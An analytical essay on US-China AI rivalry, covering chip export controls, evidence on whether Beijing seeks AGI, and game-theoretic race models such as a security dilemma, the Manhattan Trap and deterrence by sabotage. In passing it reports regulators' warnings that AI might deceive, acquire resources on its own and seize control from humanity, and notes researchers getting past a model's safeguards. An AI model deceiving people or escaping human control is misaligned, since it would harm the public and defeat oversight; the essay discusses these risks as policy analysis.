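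According to the Syrian state news agency SANA, the US-China commission's annual report of November 2026 cites CSET's study of Chinese procurement documents, which found that China's armed forces were seeking advanced Nvidia chips. Chinese exercises in 2026 included AI systems that recognised targets and divided them among weapons. The commission also reports that a shortage of realistic data holds back China's unmanned systems, a problem that more chips would not solve.

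This evidence justifies keeping chips from the Chinese armed forces and their suppliers. Whether it justifies limiting an entire country's compute is less clear, because many military tasks need only small, specialised models. The broader controls make more sense if officials cannot reliably separate civilian buyers from military ones. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese law and state investment let the government draw civilian AI companies into military work.

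A lead of a few months over China also matters less in war than it might seem. As The Cipher Brief points out, armed forces take years to make a new AI model useful in battle. The country that adopts AI faster could therefore have the military advantage even if its best models are somewhat worse.

Hacking is a stronger reason to care about small leads, because an attacker can use a new model as soon as it is ready. If for six months China had a model much better than any American one at finding software flaws, its hackers could break into many systems before defenders repaired them. But defenders benefit from such models too, and an early American lead would let them find and fix many flaws first.

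A broader concern is that AI could strengthen authoritarian governments. A government that can monitor and censor people with AI needs fewer loyal officials to stay in power, and it can sell the same tools to other governments. CNAS therefore recommends countering authoritarian digital infrastructure abroad and offering other countries alternatives compatible with democracy. Denying China the newest chips does little to stop surveillance systems that already run on older ones. The danger extends to the United States, where Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about surveillance of Americans.

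Amodei made a different case for keeping a lead in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier." He argued that democracies can slow AI development for safety only by as much as they are ahead of China, so they should make their lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Without a defined target, governments could keep using the argument to justify more controls and never slow development.

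### What the decisions rested on

Officials often gave China as a reason for their decisions, but they rarely gave AGI.

| Decision | Reasons officials gave | Evidence that AGI played a part | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Chinese weapons, military planning and human rights abuses | Sullivan's exercise and the officials' backgrounds | Earlier efforts to restrict Huawei and SMIC |
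| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | National security and control over where powerful AI is built | Reports that officials wanted to reach AGI first | Chip smuggling through third countries |
| Repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Burdens on American companies | None known | A Republican promise from 2024 |
| H200 sales to China, December 2025 | Slowing China's move to its own chips | None known; some advisers doubted AGI was near | Nvidia's lobbying and revenue for the government |
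| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Use by foreign military intelligence | None known | A report that researchers had got past the model's safeguards |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Staying ahead of adversaries | Unclear, because the new term covers all AI | Alarm over AI accidents |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Closing a gap in the chip controls | None known | The scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed |

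The repeal of Biden's order shows how easily people can use the China argument to justify a decision already made. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and Sacks later said the model proved Trump right. But the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform the previous July, so R1 cannot have been the reason for it.

Axios found a much stronger link under Biden. It reported in January 2025 that senior officials in his administration said privately that every move on AI was meant to keep China from winning. Their comments show how important China was to Biden's team, but don't separate AGI from AI in general. Edelman, the former White House official, told Brookings that competition with China does not drive most American policy, and that people overrate it because it is a simple explanation for a complicated economy. Both could be right, Edelman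 about policy as a whole and Axios about the small group that handled advanced AI.

The chip rules do not mention AGI, but that is also weak evidence that it did not matter. Export control law gives BIS clear authority to act against weapons programmes and military buyers, and a rule based on those grounds is easier to defend than one based on a forecast. An official who feared Chinese AGI and one who feared only better Chinese missiles could have written much the same rule in October 2022, but they would have disagreed later about selling the H200 to China. The first would object to almost any large sale, while the second might accept sales to civilian companies if BIS could reliably check who used the chips.

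## What China's government and laboratories are aiming at

The American case for racing to AGI assumes that China is racing too. China's central government has published a lot about its aims for AI, but very little of it concerns AGI. Several Chinese companies openly want to build AGI, so their aims may differ from the government's.

### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

In its AI plan of July 2017, the State Council aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan mentioned general AI only as a topic for basic research. The State Council also wanted the core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030. ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026) reports that the industry was expected to pass 1.2 trillion yuan ($172.6 billion) in 2025, five years early, though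 officials have some freedom in what they count as "core."

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo, about two dozen top party leaders, called for attention to the development of general AI and to its risks. The State Council's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 was mostly about using AI. The council wanted AI devices, agents and similar products to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It did not explain how it would measure adoption, and it set no comparable target for how capable China's best model should be.

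In January 2026, Xi Jinping called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). But in the same speech he warned provincial governments against reckless investment.

### The Five-Year Plan and the meaning of "general AI"

In March 2026, China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities up to 2030. The plan mentions AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. AGI appears in only one sentence, in which the government promises to encourage AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI," in the English translation in Euclera's *15th Five-Year Plan*. Trivium China's *15th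 Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document.

How much the line means depends partly on translation. The Chinese term is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and *tongyong* means "general-purpose" or "in common use." Chinese writers use the term both for AGI in the American sense and for any system that handles many kinds of task, such as a chatbot. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose AI" may be the better translation. The plan's next sentence is about developing "general-purpose" language models alongside models for particular industries, which fits that translation.

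The plan uses much more forceful language about chips. The government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and several other technologies. For very large computing clusters, which an American-style attempt at AGI would need, it promises only feasibility studies.

But the government may also have a different route to general AI in mind. The plan's section on brain science calls for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system." According to Pogled.info, a Bulgarian site relaying a ministry press conference, the industry ministry still listed brain-inspired AI among its research priorities in December 2026, along with world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. If the government expects general AI to come from such research, it could take the goal seriously and still spend little on giant language models.

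### The case that Beijing mainly wants adoption

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into physical products such as cars and robots. It attributes this to shortages of chips and money and to government policy.

The government has domestic reasons to put adoption first. China's population is shrinking and ageing, so factories and hospitals will need machines to replace retiring workers. Officials also run a personal risk if they bet on distant goals. Party and cabinet guidelines issued on 9 October 2026 warn against "swarm-like" rushes into high technology and hold officials accountable for major losses from blind investment, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. A provincial leader hoping to reach AGI by building an enormous cluster would have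 to consider that rule.

Spending supports the same conclusion. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin tells Lindsay that the United States spends over $1 trillion a year on AI and China $50 billion to $80 billion. The American total would be 12 to 20 times the Chinese one. Even the $650 billion that Chan gives for the four largest American companies would be at least eight times the Chinese total.

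Beijing has also not gathered the country's chips in one place. Graylin counts about 10 or 12 Chinese models near the frontier, and says that a food-delivery company trained one of them, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 50,000 Huawei chips. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have given those chips to its strongest laboratory. Local governments built data centres that sat partly idle, and the authorities have started to sell the surplus. The Five-Year Plan includes a national network for sharing computing power, which would help many small users but is a poor substitute for a single large training cluster.

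### The laboratories that want AGI

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main goal. In September 2025 he said its eventual goal was superintelligence. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, says it wants to teach machines to think like humans. Graylin's estimate that "one or two labs" share the American interest in AGI therefore looks too low.

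Such statements are weak evidence, though, because they are easy to make and help a company recruit researchers and attract investors. Alibaba also rents out computing power, so it benefits if customers expect AI to need much more of it. DeepSeek's early conduct is better evidence, because the company concentrated on research and did little to make money from its chatbot. Graylin describes the other companies as commercial businesses fighting to survive. Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, and MiniMax earns roughly 70% of its revenue from selling access to foreign users.

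The government did not pick DeepSeek to lead a national AGI effort. Graylin says DeepSeek began as a sideline of a hedge fund that had chips to spare after Xi's government restricted its kind of trading, and that officials hardly knew of the laboratory before January 2025. But the state has already pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release, so it could later push them towards AGI or away from it.

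### State money, the armed forces and travel limits

Investment funds guided by the Chinese state put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting. In 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more. The earlier sum averages less than $8 billion a year, while private investors put $285 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. The funds invested in many kinds of AI companies, so their spending shows only that the state wants a strong AI industry.

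China's armed forces want AI for more specific purposes. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the new Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, emphasising AI and unmanned and autonomous systems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. None of this requires AGI, so the military's interest in AI is weak evidence of an AGI programme, though it does give the United States good reason for concern.

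Restrictions on researchers are more suggestive. In May 2026 The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but rarely to employees of private companies. By late September the requirement covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

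A government would do this whether it was preparing a secret race to AGI or simply losing valuable engineers. American companies offer some researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and Meta had agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, before Beijing demanded that it undo the deal. China also has an unusual amount of talent to lose. Chan cites research by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment in which the Chinese share of authors at a leading AI conference reached as much as half in 2022.

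The secrecy is also incomplete, because Chinese companies still publish model weights and detailed papers, though that may change. According to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk, Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models. A decision to stop publishing the best models would be much stronger evidence of a race than the travel rules, particularly if the state also took control of the laboratories' chips.

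### A change of tone in 2026

Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Ma reads his presence as a sign that Beijing now treats AI as a pillar of its geopolitical strategy as well as a technology priority (*Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, 2026). In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

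Chinese regulators have also described something close to superintelligence as a danger. In its 2025 safety framework, the cyberspace regulator warned that AI might make "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence," acquire resources on its own and compete with humanity for control. The 2026 edition added that AI was becoming more capable of deception. Given these warnings, ignorance is unlikely to explain the government's silence about AGI as a goal.

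But the researchers Mint spoke to considered an existential threat remote, and their priority was to catch up with American laboratories. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) still described the leadership that month as "obsessed with state control and adoption." AI has become more important to Beijing, and officials talk about it more often as a contest with the United States, but none of the public statements describes AGI as the goal of that contest.

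### How a chip shortage can look like a lack of interest

A government that wanted AGI but lacked chips would encourage efficient models, because efficiency stretches the chips it has. It would promote robots and factory software, where China is strong, and it would probably avoid announcing a race it was losing. A government with no interest in AGI would do all of this too. Such behaviour therefore reveals little about motives, as Bayes' rule makes clear:

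new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if Beijing wants AGI soon ÷ chance of it if Beijing does not)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Beijing wants AGI soon, and that a focus on efficiency is 80% likely if it does and 90% likely if it does not. Observing that focus then lowers the chance only to 47%. These percentages are guesses, but any two likelihoods that are similar to each other would give much the same result.

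Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 is far more informative. If the roughly 600,000 chips it left waiting in Hong Kong could work together at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations a day, enough to match Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5's training in a little over three days. A government that wanted AGI within a few years would find it very hard to turn down that much computing power. If such a government had a 15% chance of refusing the chips, and one with other priorities had a 60% chance, the probability that Beijing wants AGI within a few years falls from 47% to about 18%.

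The refusal does not rule out a slower ambition. Chinese leaders who expected AGI in the late 2030s, or who feared that Washington would cut off supplies halfway, might also protect Huawei now so that they could train on Chinese chips later. They did let in some H200s to ease the shortage for training. Better evidence should come when chips are less scarce:

| Development | If Beijing wants AGI but lacks chips | If Beijing mainly wants adoption |
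|---|---|---|
| Huawei makes far more chips | Most go into a few huge training clusters | Most serve businesses, consumers and government offices |
| Officials finish the studies of very large clusters | They build one for the strongest laboratories | They shelve the idea or spread the chips across regions |
| Washington offers better chips | Beijing admits as many as the laboratories can use for training | Beijing keeps imports low to protect Huawei |
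| AI starts to speed up AI research | The state takes closer control and restricts publication | Companies go on publishing and selling products |

On present evidence, the Chinese government is probably not racing to build AGI, while a few Chinese companies would like to but cannot get the chips they need. But if an American company demonstrated something that Chinese leaders recognised as AGI, the government could redirect companies, chips and money towards it within months, though China would still have fewer chips than the United States.

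### Containment and self-reliance

Chinese leaders present American chip controls as part of an effort to hold the whole country back. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression." He was more diplomatic in Shanghai in 2026, where he said AI "should not be a solo performance by any single country," according to Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). China Daily's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase Chinese officials use for export controls. Chinese state media more bluntly accuse the United States of raising an "AI Iron Curtain."

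The complaint is hard to reconcile with Beijing's own conduct. China restricts its researchers' travel on security grounds, and in September 2026 it introduced exit bans for citizens it considers a danger to "industrial or technological security," according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Foreign governments therefore have reason to discount the principle behind the complaint. China's fear of being cut off is more credible, because Chinese companies have repeatedly lost access to American technology and Beijing has spent heavily to prepare for further cutoffs.

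At home, the containment argument makes those costs easier to defend. Officials can tell a company that has to buy slower Chinese chips that Nvidia might disappear from the market anyway, and they can justify subsidies for a factory that loses money. Each new American restriction gives them another example. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang toured the province of Jiangxi from 16 to 18 November 2026, just as Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. He called for breakthroughs wherever others have China by the throat, according to the Taiwanese report *美中AI競爭加劇 丁薛祥：哪裡卡脖子就突破哪*, from 聯合新聞網.

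Ding's stops included a laboratory that makes genetic-testing chips for breeding pigs, a field that foreign suppliers had long monopolized. The campaign for self-reliance covers much more than AI, so Beijing would almost certainly continue it even if nobody in Washington believed in AGI.

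## How the belief in a race can speed it up

A government that thinks its rival is racing has a reason to race too, even if it would prefer that neither did. Once it starts, the rival has real evidence of a race and a reason to join. Beijing is probably not racing to build AGI at present, but American policies based on the belief that it is racing could lead it to start.

### The security dilemma

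Political scientists call this kind of trap a security dilemma. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. Robert Jervis, who gave the classic account of it in 1978, argued that states assume the worst when they can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, applies the idea to AI. The political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that states could count each other's missiles, whereas progress in AI is hidden in data, code and private computing clusters. A cluster looks the same from a satellite whether it is running a chatbot or searching for flaws in foreign software.

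*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a name for the whole competition, because AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses. A security dilemma can still arise even if a state fears only some of AI's uses.

### A game with two states

A simple game shows how much the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. Two states each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. The table gives one state's payoffs, and because the game is symmetrical, it applies equally to the other.

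| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival races. The state's expected payoffs are:

restrain: 4 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 4 − 4p

race: 3 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 3 − 2p

Restraint is the better choice only if a state puts p, the chance that its rival will race, below one half. At 40%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.2. At 60%, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing is worth 1.8. The technology is the same in both cases, and both states would still do best if neither raced. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because two states that trust each other can both safely hold back.

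If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5 − 4p, which is one more than restraint whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer helps, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would race to take advantage of it.

A claim that China is already racing can raise p, the estimated chance that the other side will race. A claim that the first country to AGI will dominate the world can make racing alone look more rewarding and restraining alone look worse. If the payoff for restraining alone falls from 0 to −4 in the original game, restraint is best only when p is below one sixth, so even a government that sincerely wants mutual restraint would race on a fairly slight suspicion.

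Real governments can also race a little, watch what happens and adjust, which makes cooperation easier than in a game they play only once. But they don't fully control the companies that build AI models, and a company may keep racing for its own reasons.

### Why rivals cut corners on safety

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model has four main variables:

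- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than taking risks.
- **s** is the team's level of safety, from 0 to 1. It is also the chance that the team's AI works as intended if it wins.
- **e** is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

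Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of safety (c − s), and the team with the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the enmity between teams, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster.

In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own safety level. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

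s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams therefore mean less safety. Each team wins less often, so it less often suffers from its own carelessness, but it gains just as much from cutting a corner. More enmity also lowers safety, because it makes losing more painful. With µ set at 2, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
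|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If every team knows where it stands, the leader also has to worry about the team just behind it. Call the difference in their capabilities Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its safety to s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. That gives it a payoff of s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as the leader keeps its safety no higher than:

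s = Δ ÷ e

A bigger lead therefore allows the leader more safety, but doubling the enmity halves the safety that a given lead allows. In this model, American officials who describe a Chinese success as a catastrophe add to the enmity and so reduce the safety that their own country's lead allows.

More information and extra teams do not always increase the danger. When enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capabilities than knowing only their own. If each team knows only its own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can lower the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. The model also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, although some of it makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. Its percentages show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, but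 they do not estimate the actual risk.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about superintelligence, builds on this model. Each state either pauses or races, and racing means accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. The catastrophe can be worse than losing to the rival. Both states pause if both fear it enough, and both race if neither does. They are most likely to both race when they are nearly level. Between these cases, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. That last possibility should worry Americans who want the United States to pause alone.

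In the same model, states are more willing to pause when they are unsure whether superintelligence is possible. Confident predictions that it is near could therefore encourage racing even if they never mention China. Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more realistic because fear of losing control of AI is growing. But their evidence comes mostly from scientists and opinion polls, and governments would have to make the decision. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

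### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind a race and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to survive. Then three things should follow:

1. **War becomes more likely.** A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded.
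2. **Losing control becomes more likely and more harmful.** Only a very rapid jump in ability would keep rivals from catching up, and such a jump leaves little time to develop controls. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's.
3. **Power becomes concentrated at home.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

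The United States could avoid a high risk of war if China did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win. But if China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no race to win. A project that needs so many chips and so much power is unlikely to stay secret. And China would expect to win only if the race were close, which would remove the lead that Americans hope to use for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, because China could erase the lead by stealing the work and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't steal it.

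Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back unless it is at least 89% sure that its rival will race. But the result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at only 2. An American president who trusted the engineers to control the system, and the courts to control its owners, might value it at 12, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

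In another example, a government puts its own survival first and still races. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, so it accepts the smaller risk. If a verifiable agreement cut the 20% to 5%, the government would do better to hold back.

The argument is strongest against people who are certain that superintelligence would bring dominance, and few governments seem to be. Neither Washington nor Beijing has threatened war over the other's data centres, as a government convinced that its rival would become dominant might. A government that sees dominance as merely possible may spend heavily on AI without considering an attack. The argument would apply more strongly as the evidence for superintelligence grew.

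They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would let inspectors verify compliance with an agreement. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are deeply integrated and often work identically, so inspectors would have to see each side's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe have the better case for now, because commercial companies train the most powerful models and sell access to them.

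Rendall and colleagues name similar dangers: being overtaken, triggering a war, and losing control of AI. The danger of being overtaken is a weak argument against racing, since a country that holds back may be overtaken too, but it becomes stronger if racing makes the rival go faster. They add that a race would speed up military AI and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that it could tempt a weaker state to let AI decide on nuclear launches. The Soviet "dead hand" system, meant to allow retaliation even if the leadership was dead, is a partial precedent. Because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, two states could each go to war expecting to win.

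### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that fear of attack could stop a race instead of starting a war. The paper calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to compete harder with China.

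Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals could covertly sabotage the project. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks and finally bomb its data centres. Because each state would know this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks but describing a situation that may soon exist, as Cold War strategists described nuclear deterrence.

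The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack that everyone can see, while MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable. A government could act too late to achieve anything, or so early that it would be attacking what looked like an ordinary business. Bombing a data centre would also leave intact any copies of the model's parameters stored elsewhere.

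*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points to another weakness. If companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

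Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection, groups the ways to prevent such attacks into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. Threats of retaliation work badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection could include hiding AI facilities, but that would make rivals more suspicious, so MAIM could produce its own security dilemma. CNAS's advice to rehearse how the United States might stop China from developing AGI has a similar problem. The exercise would help American planners, but Chinese officials who heard of it would have good reason to hide their work.

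### The case for keeping a lead

Many supporters of an American lead say they want it partly for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down at the most dangerous point to work on control. The formula s = Δ ÷ e supports his argument, because it implies that a leader is less careful when its rival is close. A country that catches up can therefore make both countries less safe, even if its own researchers are cautious.

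However, a lead helps only if the country that holds it uses it to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has sought AI dominance while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals. They also doubt that China would stand by while the United States reached superintelligence first.

Aschenbrenner also expected a lead to give Washington the bargaining power to set the terms of an international safety regime. The history of nuclear arms control is discouraging. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Hatz cites research finding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The superpowers agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968, when each could destroy the other. A lead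 can still give a country something to trade, such as access to chips, if it is willing to give up some of its advantage.

It is possible to argue that the United States should keep its lead in AI without assuming that the race has a single finish line. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, describes five contests with China. Four are to invent, to use AI in national security, to use it in the economy, and to supply the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should avoid. Kahl and Mitre think the American position is weaker in the other contests than in invention. They recommend strict export controls and better security at American laboratories, along with narrow cooperation with China on accidents and safety practices. These measures would protect the American lead without treating a Chinese success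 as the end of the contest.

Kreps makes an unusual case for speed. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a quick and fairly open transition would shorten it. AGI could then help leaders foresee how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a sanction, so fewer crises would start from misunderstandings.

Her argument depends on openness, but a race gives governments good reasons for secrecy. She concedes that the side that reveals more could be at a disadvantage, but suggests that outsiders could track chips and energy use without seeing the models. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so "fast" in her argument might still leave a decade or more to prepare.

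Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, answers in the same collection that speed is the danger. He reports that AI companies had cut outside testing of new models to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held a finished model back for many months. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage accepts that companies may have become better at testing, but notes that they were still releasing models with flaws they could have found. His evidence is stronger than Kreps's because it describes what companies have done. But it comes from competition between American companies, so it provides little information about China.

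### What the missile gap shows

The United States has overestimated a rival before. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about his factories, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates.

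Satellite photographs soon showed that the gap favoured the United States. By September 1961, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The Kennedy administration kept building anyway, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and then expanded its intercontinental force, passing the American total around 1970.

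A mistaken belief helped to start a build-up that continued after the mistake was corrected, because by 1961 the missile programmes had factories, budgets and political supporters. It is harder to say how much the American build-up added to the Soviet one, because Moscow wanted a large missile force in any case.

Rendall and colleagues compare technology companies' warnings about China with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. The missile gap fits that pattern well. But Americans in 1960 were wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, while Americans today know that they have far more AI chips than China. They are mostly uncertain about what China intends, which satellite images can't show.

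### Which measures provoked which replies

The AGI framing sped up a race only if it led the United States to take actions it would not otherwise have taken, and those actions led China to work harder on AGI. Both steps can be checked against the record of U.S. measures and China's responses.

| Measure | Reply | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| American AI chip controls, October 2022 | Chinese licences for gallium and germanium | 10 months |
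| American controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools, 2 December 2024 | Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 1 day |
| American tariffs, April 2025 | Chinese licences for seven rare earths | Days |
| American return of Nvidia's H20 to China, summer 2025 | Chinese pressure on companies to avoid the chip | Weeks |
| American 50% ownership rule, September 2025 | Chinese controls on rare earths and foreign-made goods | 10 days |
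| Those Chinese controls, October 2025 | American threat of a 100% tariff, then a truce | 3 weeks |
| American limits on renting chips abroad, November 2026 | Chinese protest, but no new mineral controls | Days |

The short intervals strongly suggest that each government was responding to the other. The Chinese ban of December 2024 came so quickly that officials must have prepared it in advance. But most of the responses were trade restrictions, which can raise tension without bringing AGI closer. At least one trigger, the tariffs of April 2025, had nothing to do with AGI. The governments also eased tensions at times, as with the truce over rare earths.

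Some evidence supports the American step. A wish to reach AGI first reportedly helped motivate the broad chip controls and the AI Diffusion Rule, and it may explain why they covered all of China's AI industry instead of just military suppliers. But Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race. Rendall and colleagues point to its repeated loosening of the chip controls, including the approval of H200 sales.

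The case that belief in a race speeds up AGI development is weaker for China. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. In 2026 the Chinese government allowed in only a small share of the Nvidia H200 chips that China could have imported.

The chip controls could still bring a race closer indirectly, because they encouraged China's own chip industry. If that industry eventually makes good chips in large numbers, a future Chinese leader could start a race to AGI that China's current leaders could not win. The United States would then have helped create the competitor it feared, though controls on memory and chipmaking tools have delayed that outcome.

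### Where commerce explains the pace better

Business competition is a simpler explanation than government rivalry for most of the speed of AI development. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a product, and its success set off a contest for users and investors. The Chinese Politburo called for attention to general AI five months after ChatGPT's release, so a commercial product may have done as much to interest Beijing in it as any American strategy.

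The largest American technology companies are spending heavily on AI mainly because they expect demand for it and fear losing customers to one another. Chinese companies also need to win customers and satisfy shareholders.

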